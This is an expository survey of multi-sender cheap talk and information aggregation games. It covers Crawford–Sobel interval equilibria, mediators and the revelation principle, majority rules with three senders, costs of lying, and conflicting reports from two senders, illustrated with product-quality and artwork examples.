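# Information aggregation games: several senders advising one receiver who does not know the state

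## The game, the players' payoffs and what a single sender can convey

An information aggregation game is a model of advice. Several senders know something about a fact that matters to everyone involved, but the receiver does not know it. Each sender sends her a message, and she then chooses an action that affects them all. The senders have their own interests and are free to lie, so the theory is about how much of their knowledge can still influence her decision.

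*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) is motivated by chief executives who consult investment bankers and political leaders who consult military advisers. A bank earns money from the mergers it advises on, and an adviser's career can depend on the decision he advises on. *Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) is motivated by websites that combine many people's reviews into one recommendation, where the reader cannot tell which reviewers want her to buy.

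The subject grew out of Crawford and Sobel's (1982) single-sender model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Messages in that model are cheap talk, meaning that they have no direct effect on payoffs, nobody can verify them and they bind nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still be useful, despite the name, because people respond to them and a misinformed receiver makes mistakes. If her mistakes hurt the sender too, he has a reason to tell her the truth, or at least some of it.

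Later work added more senders. What the receiver can learn from them depends on how many there are, which way each wants to sway her decision, what each knows, whether they can collude and whether lying lowers a sender's payoff. But almost every concept used to analyze these larger games already appears with one sender.

### The formal game

The senders are $S=\{1,\dots,n\}$ and the receiver is $r$. The state $\omega$ is the unknown fact that determines how good each action is for each player. The set of possible states is $\Omega$, and their probabilities are given by a prior $p$ that is common knowledge. The receiver has a set $A$ of actions and the senders have a set $M$ of messages. Player $i$'s payoff $u_i(\omega,a)$ depends on the state and the action but not on the messages, which is the formal meaning of "cheap" in "cheap talk".

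A play of the game goes as follows.

1. Chance draws a state $\omega$ according to $p$.
2. Each sender learns $\omega$, or in some versions only a noisy or partial signal of it. The receiver learns nothing.
3. Each sender $i$ sends a message $m_i$.
4. The receiver hears the messages and takes an action $a$, and every player $i$ gets $u_i(\omega,a)$.

This is essentially the definition in Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024), *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*. Details vary between models. Krishna and Morgan's experts, for example, speak in public one after the other, so the second hears the first. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course in game theory that, with one sender, every message can be relabelled with the response it produces, so $M$ never needs more than one message for each probability distribution over actions.

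A small example will serve throughout. A product is good, middling or bad, with probability 1/3 each, and a buyer has to decide whether to buy it. If she does not, everyone gets 0. If she does, the payoffs are these:

| Quality | Buyer | Each seller |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +2 | +1 |
| Middling | −1 | +1 |
| Bad | −2 | −2 |

The sellers want a sale unless the product is bad, perhaps because complaints about a bad product would cost them more than the sale brings in. So they agree with the buyer when the product is good and when it is bad. The middling state is a disagreement state, meaning that a seller and the buyer would want different actions even if both knew the state.

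With no information, buying gives the receiver $(2-1-2)/3=-1/3$ on average, so she doesn't buy and gets 0. With full information, she buys only the good product and gets 2/3 on average. Advice can therefore be worth between 0 and 2/3 to her.

### Equilibrium

The standard solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each sender's message must be optimal for him in every state, given how the receiver responds and what the other senders do. The receiver's action must be optimal for her after every message, given what she then believes about the state. Her beliefs must follow from the senders' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

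Bayes' rule cannot fix the receiver's beliefs after a message that no sender sends in equilibrium, so the theorist may choose them. This freedom matters little with one sender. Krishna and Morgan note that in their setting the weaker concept of Bayesian equilibrium, which does not require sensible behaviour after unexpected messages, gives the same set of outcomes. With two senders, the two concepts are no longer equivalent.

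An outcome gives the probability that the receiver takes each action in each state. In the example, it is three numbers, the probabilities that she buys a good, a middling and a bad product. Outcomes are more useful to compare than strategies, because many strategies differ only in wording. Farrell and Rabin point out that an applicant who says "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low communicates perfectly well if the employer understands the code.

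One equilibrium always exists. If the receiver ignores all messages, a sender may as well make noises that have nothing to do with the state, and if he does that, she is right to ignore him. This is the babbling equilibrium. At the other end is a fully revealing equilibrium, in which the receiver always learns the state. With one sender, and a single best action $a_r(\omega)$ for the receiver in each state, such an equilibrium exists exactly when

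$$u_1(\omega,a_r(\omega))\;\ge\;u_1(\omega,a_r(\omega'))\quad\text{for all }\omega,\omega',$$

that is, when the sender never wants her to mistake one state for another.

Babbling is implausible when the players share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, and Farrell and Rabin call it absurd in such a case. The usual practice, which Krishna and Morgan mostly follow, is to look at the most informative equilibrium. This is a choice, because a theorem that advice can be informative shows only what the players could sustain if they expected it of each other, and they might not expect it.

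### One seller

Now let a single seller, who knows the quality, advise the buyer. Suppose first that some of his messages make a purchase more likely than others. When the product is good or middling, he wants the sale, so he sends a message with the highest purchase probability. When it is bad, he sends one with the lowest, which reveals that the product is bad, and she declines it. After the other messages, good and middling are equally likely on average, so buying is worth $(2-1)/2=1/2$ on average. At least one of these messages must therefore make her buy for certain. Then all of them must, since the seller would otherwise switch to the one that does.

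If instead every message leads to the same purchase probability, the messages don't affect the receiver's decision. Buying without information loses her money, so she never buys.

So there are exactly two equilibrium outcomes. Either she never buys, or she buys whenever the product is not bad. The second gives the buyer $(2-1)/3=1/3$ and the seller 2/3. The seller can credibly separate "bad" from "not bad" and can go no further, because whatever he might say to vouch for a good product he would say about a middling one too. Against full information the buyer loses 1/3, all of it from middling products. (Three sellers who all know the quality can close that gap completely.)

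Arieli and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that with one sender, two actions and any number of states, only one arrangement needs to be checked, in which the sender names the action he prefers and the receiver takes it. If she is willing to follow him, this is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is better for both players. If she is not, no equilibrium is better for both than babbling.

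Whether she is willing depends on what she expects to lose in the disagreement states. Their own example is a seller of an artwork that is equally likely to be an original, a near-perfect fake or an obvious fake. The seller gains 1 from selling either of the first two and loses 5 in reputation from selling an obvious fake. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying either fake. The pattern of agreement is the same as in the product example, but the message "not an obvious fake" leaves the buyer with an expected payoff of $(1-5)/2=-2$ from buying. She never buys, so both players get nothing, although both would like to trade originals and could do better if the seller knew less.

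### Mediators and the two constraints

Many results about these games put a mediator between the senders and the receiver. A mediator is a device with no interests that collects the senders' reports and recommends an action to the receiver by a fixed rule. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) models it as an extra player who is indifferent between all outcomes and can therefore commit to any rule. The senders and the receiver cannot commit, meaning that they cannot fix in advance what information they will reveal or how they will respond to messages.

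Say the mediator recommends $a$ with probability $d(a\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)$ when the reports are $m_1,\dots,m_n$. Two kinds of inequality decide whether the rule works. The truth-telling constraint requires that no sender gain by misreporting when the others report truthfully. If all senders know the state, this means that for every sender $i$ and all states $\omega$ and $\omega'$,

$$\sum_a d(a\mid\omega,\dots,\omega)\,u_i(\omega,a)\;\ge\;\sum_a d(a\mid\omega,\dots,\omega',\dots,\omega)\,u_i(\omega,a),$$

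where on the right only sender $i$ reports $\omega'$. With several senders a lone liar makes the reports conflict, and the mediator's rule can respond to the conflict. With one sender there is no conflict to notice, and he can pass for any state he likes.

The obedience constraint requires that the receiver do at least as well by following the recommendation as by ignoring it. Writing $o(a\mid\omega)$ for the outcome when everyone is truthful, it says that for every recommended action $a$ and every alternative $a'$,

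$$\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,o(a\mid\omega)\,\bigl[u_r(\omega,a)-u_r(\omega,a')\bigr]\;\ge\;0 .$$

With only two actions this is simpler still, as Arieli and colleagues show in their 2023 paper. The receiver obeys the mediator if and only if obeying gives her at least as much as the better of the two fixed actions, always buying or never buying. If she gained by buying when the mediator said "don't", she would also gain by always buying, because that differs from obeying only in those cases.

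Mediators matter even where none exists because of the revelation principle. It holds that any outcome the players can reach in equilibrium through any system of communication can also be reached if the senders report honestly to a mediator and the receiver obeys its recommendations. The proof uses a mediator that simulates the players' original strategies. It works out what each sender would have said in the state he reports, and recommends the action the receiver would have taken in response. Anyone who could gain by lying to this mediator or disobeying it could also have gained by deviating in the original game, which equilibrium rules out.

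Sugaya and Wolitzky trace the principle's most general form to a 1982 paper by the economist Roger Myerson on one-shot games. They also show that it can fail in games with several stages under a stricter notion of equilibrium, but this does not affect the one-shot game above. The principle saves a great deal of work, because one can solve a list of linear inequalities instead of searching through all conceivable languages. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, write out the same inequalities for games in which every player may have private information and an action to take. They also examine what happens if an informed player with a stake in the result picks the device. Some equilibria then disappear, sometimes including the one that this player would have chosen before learning anything, so the set of equilibria depends on the assumption that the mediator has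 no stake in the result.

In the product example with one seller, suppose the mediator recommends buying with probabilities $x_G$, $x_M$ and $x_B$ in the three states. A seller with a good or a middling product wants the larger of $x_G$ and $x_M$, so truth-telling requires the two to be equal, say to $x$. It also requires $x_B\le x$. Obedience requires $2x-x-2x_B\ge 0$, or $x_B\le x/2$. The mediator can therefore recommend bad products up to half as often as the others and the buyer will still follow the recommendations, which direct talk could not achieve. But the buyer's payoff is $(x-2x_B)/3$, which is at most 1/3, so in this example a mediator makes more outcomes possible without raising the buyer's best payoff.

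### When the sender wants the same thing in every state

In the product example, the seller's preferences depend on the state enough for the seller to convey one distinction. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which the sender's preferences do not depend on it enough. A firm is deciding whether to give an applicant a demanding job or an undemanding one. It wants her in the demanding job only if her ability is high, and it initially considers high and low ability equally likely. If the demanding job pays better and the firm can hardly monitor her work, she wants that job whatever her ability. She would then say whatever made the firm more likely to give it to her, whether her ability was high or low, so her words would carry no information.

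That conclusion depends on there being only two actions. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid, with two equally likely states, 1 and 2, and three actions, 0, 1 and 2. The sender's payoff is the number of the action. The receiver gets 0 from action 0. If she takes action 1 or 2, she gets 1/3 when it matches the state and loses 1 when it doesn't, so she takes one of them only when she is at least 3/4 sure of the state. Without advice she takes action 0.

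Suppose the sender always says "two" in state 2, and in state 1 says "two" with probability 1/3 and "one" otherwise. After "one", the receiver knows the state is 1 and takes action 1. After "two", she believes the state is 2 with probability 3/4, so she is indifferent between actions 0 and 2 and chooses each with probability 1/2. Both messages give the sender an expected payoff of 1, so he has no reason to deviate. The receiver gets 1/9 on average instead of 0.

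A sender whose preferences don't depend on the state can still convey information about it, but only if every message he uses gives him the same payoff. Wolitzky is wary of such equilibria, and they do look fragile, because the sender has to mix differently in the two states although he is indifferent in both. If he had even slight private tastes about the receiver's actions, they would probably determine his message, which would then no longer depend on the state.

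### A constant bias on a line

Crawford and Sobel's model puts the sender between full agreement and hopeless conflict. In its most used version the state $\theta$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the action $a$ is a number, and both players suffer quadratic losses:

$$u_r=-(a-\theta)^2,\qquad u_s=-(a-\theta-b)^2 .$$

The receiver wants the action to equal the state. The sender wants it to exceed the state by $b>0$, his bias. Two senders have like biases if both want to pull the receiver in the same direction and opposing biases if they want to pull in opposite directions.

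Full revelation fails because, if the receiver believed every report, the sender in state $\theta$ would report $\theta+b$. Discounting his reports does not help her, because he adds back whatever she subtracts. Farrell and Rabin's solution is vagueness. If only a few messages have any effect, the smallest possible exaggeration may be too large to benefit him.

Any two actions $a<a'$ that both occur in the same equilibrium must be at least $2b$ apart. The sender's ideal point $\theta+b$ rises with the state, so he is indifferent between the two actions at only one state $\theta^*$, where $\theta^*+b$ is their midpoint. He strictly prefers $a$ below $\theta^*$ and $a'$ above it. When the receiver takes $a$, she therefore knows that the state is at most $\theta^*$, so $a\le\theta^*$. Since the midpoint is $\theta^*+b$, $a'$ is at least $\theta^*+2b$, and hence at least $2b$ above $a$. This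 gap means that an equilibrium can have only finitely many actions, and the states that lead to each action form an interval. Every equilibrium therefore divides $[0,1]$ into finitely many intervals, and the sender reveals only which one contains the state.

The boundaries follow from the same indifference. Call them $0=\theta_0<\theta_1<\dots<\theta_N=1$. On learning that the state lies between $\theta_{n-1}$ and $\theta_n$, the receiver takes the midpoint. A sender exactly at the boundary $\theta_n$ must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, so his ideal point is halfway between them:

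$$\theta_n+b=\frac12\left(\frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2}+\frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2}\right),$$

which rearranges to

$$\theta_{n+1}-\theta_n=(\theta_n-\theta_{n-1})+4b .$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one before it. The sender's messages therefore become less precise in the direction he likes to exaggerate, which makes sense because he would want to claim that the state is high even if it were not.

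If the first interval has length $\ell$, the $N$ lengths add up to $N\ell+2bN(N-1)=1$. Since $\ell$ has to be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if $2bN(N-1)<1$. For two intervals this means $b<1/4$. A sender with a bias of 1/4 or more can therefore convey nothing, even though at $b=1/4$ he and the receiver both want a much higher action in state 1 than in state 0.

When $b=1/40$, a case that Krishna and Morgan use, the condition becomes $N(N-1)<20$, so at most four intervals are possible. With four, their lengths are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the boundaries are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the receiver's actions are 0.05, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.8. At the boundary 0.3, the sender's ideal action is 0.325, which is 0.125 away from both 0.2 and 0.45, so he is indifferent between them, as equilibrium requires. In state 0.25, his ideal action is 0.275. He tells the truth and gets 0.2 because the next higher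 action, 0.45, is farther from his ideal.

The receiver's expected loss is the variance of the state that remains after the message. An interval of length $\ell$ contributes $\ell^3/12$, and the sum for $N$ intervals works out at $\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$. For $b=1/40$ the four possible equilibria compare like this:

| Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
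| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.0215 |
| 3 | 0.233, 0.567 | 0.0109 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0083 |

Advice from one slightly biased sender removes nine tenths of the receiver's loss. The sender's expected loss is the receiver's plus $b^2$, so before he learns the state he ranks the four equilibria as she does. Crawford and Sobel prove, under conditions that cover this case, that the equilibrium with the most intervals is the best for both players before the sender learns the state, and that the receiver does better in it when the two players' preferences are closer. At $b=1/9$, for example, that equilibrium has only two intervals and her expected loss is 0.0332. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs the proof of Crawford and Sobel's existence theorem, which still holds.

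Wolitzky also reports a test, due to Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel, that gives a reason to expect the finest equilibrium to arise. The test requires that a sender in the lowest state not wish he could prove it. The lowest state is the only one that an upward-biased sender would never falsely claim, so the receiver ought to believe a sender who claims it. With $b=1/40$, only the four-interval equilibrium passes. With three intervals, the sender in state 0 faces the action 0.117 but would like 0.025, so he would rather reveal his state and get 0. With four intervals he faces 0.05, which is exactly as far from his ideal as 0 is, so he gains nothing by revealing it.

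Some of this depends on the state being continuous. If the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, a sender with a bias of at most 1/8 reveals it fully, because claiming the next state up would bring the receiver's action no closer to his ideal. In Wolitzky's example the bias is 3/16, and full revelation fails because in state 0 the sender would rather claim 1/4, which misses his ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. For any fixed bias, full revelation also fails if the grid of states is fine enough.

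In this model, unlike the product example, a mediator does help the receiver, and it helps by adding noise. Blume, Board and Kawamura, in *Noisy Talk* (2007), found that if messages sometimes go astray, both players can end up better off. An example with $b=1/10$, which Wolitzky takes from later work by Krishna and Morgan, makes the mechanism visible. Direct talk in a single round allows two intervals with a boundary at 0.3 and a loss of 0.0308. Now let a mediator recommend 0.1 if the reported state is below 0.2. For higher reports it recommends 0.6 with probability 4/9, and otherwise 0.3 or 0.7 according to whether the report is below or above 0.4. (In the original the players get the same effect without a mediator, through a second round of talk that goes ahead only with some probability.)

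A sender in state 0.2 prefers action 0.3. He loses 0.04 if he reports low, which leads to action 0.1. His expected loss is also 0.04 if he reports high, which may lead to exactly 0.3 but carries a 4/9 risk of 0.6. The risk of overshooting keeps senders in lower states from exaggerating, and the receiver gets finer information when there is no noise. Her loss falls to 0.0300. For biases below 1/8, no mediator can improve on this construction.

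The gain is small, and most of the receiver's loss at this bias comes from her inability to commit. If she could commit to letting the sender choose any action up to 0.9, he would pick $\theta+0.1$ whenever the limit allowed it, and her loss would be only about 0.0087. She cannot do this in a cheap talk game, because once she could infer the state from his choice she would want to subtract the 0.1, and he knows this.

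## Three or more senders who all know the state

A single seller in the product example cannot convince the buyer that a product is good, because he would say the same of a middling one. If three sellers know the quality and send her messages at the same time, she can learn the exact quality, even though each has the same payoffs as the single seller and would like to sell her a middling product.

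### The majority rule

Each seller names the true quality. The buyer believes whatever at least two of them say, and buys only if they say "good". If one seller lies about a middling product, the other two still say "middling" and she declines, so no seller gains by lying alone. The buyer has no reason to deviate, because she already takes her best action in every state. She gets 2/3, the most that advice can be worth to her. Each seller gets 1/3, half of what the lone seller got.

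With three or more senders who all know the state, there is an equilibrium in which the senders report truthfully and the receiver follows the majority, whatever the senders want. In this equilibrium, the receiver does as well as if she saw the state herself. Arieli and colleagues (2024) state this result for any number of states and actions.

In an equilibrium where all three sellers tell the truth, two never say "middling" while the third says "good". The theorist can therefore choose what the buyer would believe if this happened, and can assume she would believe the two who agree. If all three name different qualities, the theorist can assign her any belief, because one seller lying alone cannot produce three different reports.

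The receiver can identify a lone liar when there are at least three senders. If one of $n\ge 3$ senders lies, the other $n-1$ send identical true reports, and no other value can appear that often. If there are only two senders and they disagree, each value appears once, so the receiver can't tell which of them lied.

### What a mediator can sustain

The majority rule can do much more than inform the receiver. Give the reports to a mediator instead, and it can use the state it learns to produce almost any outcome. Write

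$$U_a=\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,u_r(\omega,a),\qquad E_r(o)=\sum_\omega p(\omega)\sum_a o(a\mid\omega)\,u_r(\omega,a)$$

for the receiver's expected payoff from always taking action $a$ and from the outcome $o$. Arieli and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that with a mediator, at least three senders and two actions, 0 and 1, an outcome $o$ is possible in equilibrium if and only if

$$E_r(o)\ge U_0\quad\text{and}\quad E_r(o)\ge U_1 .$$

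One direction is immediate. The receiver can always ignore the mediator and take a fixed action, so she won't accept less than the better of $U_0$ and $U_1$.

For the other direction, let the mediator find the state $\omega$ that a majority of the senders report and recommend each action $a$ with probability $o(a\mid\omega)$. A single liar does not change the majority or these probabilities, so the truth-telling constraint holds. The receiver is willing to obey because, with only two actions, the obedience constraint is equivalent to the two inequalities above.

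The condition does not depend on the senders' payoffs. Under the majority rule, the mediator makes the same recommendation whether or not one sender lies, so that sender's truth-telling constraint holds with equality whatever his payoffs are. Arieli and colleagues conclude that the senders have no bargaining power.

In the product example the condition becomes

$$x_M+2x_B\le 2x_G,$$

where $x_G$, $x_M$ and $x_B$ are again the probabilities that the buyer buys a good, a middling and a bad product. With one seller, $x_G$ and $x_M$ also had to be equal. The new freedom allows the buyer's best outcome, $x_G=1$ and $x_M=x_B=0$, but it also allows some very odd ones. Suppose the mediator recommends buying good and bad products and declining middling ones. The buyer breaks even when she obeys, so she gets 0, and each seller gets $(1-2)/3=-1/3$. The sellers would all prefer no trade at all. Yet when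 the product is bad, each of them reports "bad" and loses 2 from the sale, because the other two reports already settle the recommendation.

This outcome is impossible with only two sellers. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2022) show in *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* that the outcomes a mediator can sustain with two senders depend on which action each sender prefers in each state.

### Why the proof needs two actions

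With two actions, the receiver can disobey a recommendation only by taking the other action. If there are three, the receiver can follow some recommendations and replace others, and comparing the outcome with fixed actions no longer accounts for every such plan.

Suppose the buyer can also rent the product, which brings her half the gain or loss of buying it. The outcome in which she buys good products and rents the others gives her $(2-\tfrac12-1)/3=1/6$, which is better than always buying, always renting or always declining. But she won't obey the mediator's recommendation to rent. She would infer from it that the product is middling or bad, so renting would lose her 3/4 on average, while declining would lose her nothing. Her best plan, which does better than any fixed action, is to buy when the mediator recommends buying and to decline when it recommends renting.

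The general condition is the full list of obedience constraints, which *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) sets out for any number of actions. Three actions give six inequalities, compared with two for two actions. With at least three senders, the majority rule still prevents any one of them from gaining by misreporting, so the obedience constraints alone determine what a mediator can sustain.

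Those are the outcomes a designer could achieve by observing the state directly and committing to a rule for what to reveal. In Bergemann and Morris's example, a government wants a firm to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability, and the firm gains 0.55 by investing in the good state and loses 1 by investing in the bad one. The government can get the firm to invest every time in the good state and 55% of the time in the bad one, so the firm's average gain is zero. A mediator who had to learn the state from three officials could do the same, even if the officials opposed the investment.

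### Without a mediator

In the direct game, the receiver reads the messages herself and must act optimally on what she learns from them. The fully informed outcome is still possible, since it requires her only to act optimally. But she declines a product if the messages reveal that it is middling, so she can end up buying middling products only if the messages leave her unsure of their quality.

Sometimes the senders can arrange this by using fewer distinct messages. Suppose the three sellers say only "bad" or "not bad", and the buyer follows the majority. After "not bad" she buys, as she did on the advice of a single seller. This equilibrium gives her 1/3 instead of 2/3. The odd outcome above is also possible without a mediator, if the sellers use one message for both good and bad products and another for middling ones.

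Other outcomes depend on chance in a way that the sellers cannot reproduce in one round of direct talk, when each chooses his message independently. For example, a mediator can get the buyer to buy every good product, every middling one and half of the bad ones, which leaves her with a payoff of 0.

The buyer would have to buy after any combination of messages that can occur when the product is good. She would decline after any other combination, since buying would then lose her money. For her to decline half of the bad products, at least one seller must sometimes send a message when the product is bad that he never sends when it is good. She declines whenever she receives that message, regardless of what the others send. But he loses 2 if she buys a bad product, so he would send it every time the product is bad, and she would never buy a bad product.

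More elaborate conversations can narrow this gap. As Arieli and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper, a 2006 distributed computing result by Ittai Abraham and others shows that players can in most cases replace a mediator by talking over private channels on which nobody can impersonate anyone else. The players must either be able to punish anyone caught deviating or accept a very small probability of error.

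### Nobody is pivotal

A sender is pivotal if changing his message would change the receiver's action, given what the others send. If the receiver follows the majority and the other senders are truthful, no sender is pivotal. Each sender is therefore indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the equilibrium requires him to tell the truth anyway.

He has a reason to settle it the other way. Suppose the product is middling and he thinks that each of the other two will say "good" with some small probability $\varepsilon$, independently. With probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ exactly one of them does, and then his own "good" makes the sale. In every other case his message makes no difference. Saying "good" about a middling product is therefore never worse for him than the truth and is sometimes better. (In their 2023 paper Arieli and colleagues informally describe truth-telling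 in mechanisms of this kind as a dominant strategy, but in this example it is not.)

The equilibrium with the words "bad" and "not bad" does not have this weakness. Each seller's message is a vote for the action he wants, so he would send it even if he thought it might be decisive. The sellers also prefer this equilibrium, because it gives each of them 2/3 instead of 1/3. But the buyer gets 1/3, the same as with a single seller. She gains from having three sellers only if they tell the truth when they have no reason to.

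The game has many other equilibria. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) note in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* that babbling is always an equilibrium in cheap talk with several senders. The buyer may also listen to one seller and ignore the other two, who then have no reason to say anything informative. Or the sellers may say "bad" for good products and "good" for bad ones. If the buyer knows that the words are reversed, the outcome is the same as under the majority rule. If she takes them literally, she buys the bad products, and a lone seller who uses the words literally cannot correct her because the other two outvote him. So the majority rule works only if the players already share an understanding of what the messages mean.

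### A small cost of lying

The tie disappears if a false report makes the sender worse off, for example by damaging its reputation. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies news sources that each report on a number $\theta$ to a receiver with two actions. Source $j$ loses $k_jC_j(r_j,\theta)$ by reporting $r_j$. This loss is zero for a true report and grows with the distance from the truth. Most of the paper is about one or two sources, but it also gives a result for $n\ge3$ sources.

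If the receiver is certain that a report is true whenever at least $n-1$ of the $n$ sources agree on it, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which every source tells the truth. A source who deviates alone does not change what the receiver believes or does, so the only effect of his lie is its cost to him. Telling the truth is therefore strictly better for him, however small his cost of lying $k_j$ is and whatever his bias.

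However, a small cost of lying protects only against small doubts about the other senders. Suppose any lie costs a seller 0.01 in the product example. If he suspects that each of the other two lies about a middling product with probability $\varepsilon$, he compares this cost with $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, his expected gain from making the sale. He tells the truth only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.5%. With five sellers, he would be pivotal only if exactly two of the other four lied, which has probability $6\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)^2$, so he tells the truth as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 4%. Adding senders therefore lets the rule tolerate larger doubts, at least if the senders decide independently whether to lie.

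The cost of lying also makes babbling hard to sustain. A sender whom the receiver ignores will tell the truth because that is least costly, and Sanesi and Vaccari point out that she should then stop ignoring him. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) contains the same observation about a model with two senders.

The equilibrium that the sellers prefer can survive, though. Suppose all three say "good" when the product is good or middling and "bad" when it is bad, and the buyer declines unless all three say "good". When the product is middling, lying costs each seller 0.01, but telling the truth would lose him a sale worth 1, so he strictly prefers to lie. The buyer's response is reasonable too, since a seller has little reason to call a good product middling. She still gets only 1/3. Whether a small cost of lying helps her therefore depends on what she does when one seller contradicts the other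 two. It helps if she trusts the other two, as Sanesi and Vaccari assume. They present their result as a proof that a truthful equilibrium exists, not that it is the only one.

A stronger result holds when someone can commit to a rule. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, consider people who strictly prefer to tell the truth whenever lying would not get them a better outcome. They show that, with at least three such people, a planner can design a procedure whose equilibria all lead to the outcomes he wants, provided his goal satisfies No Veto Power, which requires him to accept any option that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first. The buyer cannot commit to a procedure's outcome as the planner can, because she decides only after reading the messages.

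Reporting costs don't stop sellers from lying together. Two of the three can agree to call a middling product good, and under the majority rule each then loses 0.01 to the reporting cost and gains 1. The majority rule also requires all the senders to know the same thing, since otherwise honest reports can disagree. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, find equilibria close to full revelation when the senders' errors are small and the set of possible states is large enough. But *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) models senders with noisy signals and finds that the receiver cannot fully learn the state, however many senders she hears from.

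## Two senders who both know the state: what to do when their reports conflict

With only two senders, the receiver has no majority to follow when the reports conflict, so her response has to deter both from lying.

Suppose she expects both to tell the truth, and sender 1 reports $\omega$ while sender 2 reports $\omega'$. A single lie can produce this conflict in two ways. Either the state is $\omega'$ and sender 1 lied, or the state is $\omega$ and sender 2 lied. Her response $a$ makes neither lie profitable if

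$$u_1(\omega',a)\le u_1(\omega',a_r(\omega'))\quad\text{and}\quad u_2(\omega,a)\le u_2(\omega,a_r(\omega)).$$

A fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if, for every possible conflict, the receiver has a response that deters both senders from lying and is optimal for her under some belief about the state. The second requirement is weak because truthful reports never conflict, so Bayes' rule does not restrict what she believes after a conflict.

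### Two sellers with the same interests

Suppose two sellers have the payoffs of the product example, and the buyer declines whenever their reports differ. If the product is good, both say so and she buys. A seller who lied would lose a sale he wants. If it is middling, both say "middling" and she declines. She would still decline if one seller said "good", because the reports would differ. If it is bad, neither seller wants a sale, so neither has a reason to lie. The buyer therefore gets 2/3, as she did with three sellers. When the reports conflict, declining is optimal for her if she believes the worse one.

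A second seller can make trade possible when a single seller could not. In the artwork example, a lone seller who would also sell near-perfect fakes never persuades the buyer to buy. If two sellers know what the artwork is, and the buyer buys only when both call it an original, neither can pass off a near-perfect fake on his own. She then buys the originals, and she and both sellers each get 1/3 instead of nothing.

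Not every outcome that a mediator could sustain with three senders is still available. Arieli and colleagues (2022) work out what is possible with two senders and two actions. Suppose sender 1 wants a purchase in state $\omega$ and sender 2 wants to prevent one in state $\omega'$. Let $q$ be the probability of a purchase when sender 1 reports $\omega'$ and sender 2 reports $\omega$. If the state is $\omega$, sender 1 is the liar, so $q$ must not exceed the purchase probability $x_\omega$ that he gets by telling the truth. If the state is $\omega'$, sender 2 is the liar, so $q$ must not be below $x_{\omega'}$. Hence

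$$x_{\omega'}\le q\le x_\omega .$$

The same holds with the senders' roles swapped. They prove that these inequalities, taken over all pairs of states, are also sufficient for a mediator to get the truth from both senders. The receiver's obedience constraint must also hold.

For the two sellers, the inequalities prevent the buyer from buying bad products more often than good or middling ones. This rules out the odd outcome in which she buys good and bad products but declines middling ones. With three sellers, the mediator could ignore a lone seller who called a bad product middling. With only two, if one reports middling and the other reports bad, the mediator cannot tell who is lying. Declining would reward a seller who called a bad product middling, and buying would reward one who called a middling product bad.

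Arieli and colleagues also find the receiver's best equilibrium. If no sender is ever indifferent between the two actions, one of these four rules is always best for her:

- do what sender 1 wants in every state
- do what sender 2 wants in every state
- buy only in states where all three players want a purchase
- buy except in states where none of the three does

She needs no mediator for any of them. For example, to buy only when all three want the purchase, she can ask the senders to say "yes" in exactly those states and buy only if both do. In the product example, this rule gives her the full 2/3.

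The sellers might prefer a different equilibrium. In the artwork example, a mediator could also recommend one near-perfect fake in five. Each seller would then get 0.4 instead of 1/3, but the buyer would only break even, because she loses five times as much on a fake as she gains on an original. In general, when the senders share the same interests, their best equilibrium either gives them what they want in every state or leaves the receiver no better off than without advice. Arieli and colleagues give an example with six states in which two such senders get 0.754 each in their best equilibrium. A single sender would get 0.5 from cheap talk, or 0.758 if he could commit in advance to what he reveals.

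### A promoter and a rival

Suppose that instead of the two sellers, the buyer hears from a promoter who wants a sale whatever the quality and a rival who never wants one. She learns nothing she can use, even though both know the quality exactly and she can compare their reports.

Let $q(m_1,m_2)$ be the probability that she buys after the messages $m_1$ and $m_2$. In every state, the promoter chooses his message to maximize $q$ and the rival chooses his to minimize it, even if they care more about the result in some states than in others. They therefore play the same zero-sum game in every state. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so the probability of a purchase is a constant $v$, whatever the quality.

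Her expected payoff is then $v$ times what she would get by always buying, which is $-v/3$ in the product example. She can get 0 by never buying, so $v$ must be 0. In any such game with two actions, her payoff is an average of what she would get from always taking each action, so the advice cannot help her.

When the promoter calls the product good and the rival calls it bad, every response by the receiver rewards lying in at least one state. If the product is bad, any chance that she buys it rewards the promoter for lying, and if it is good, any chance that she declines rewards the rival for lying.

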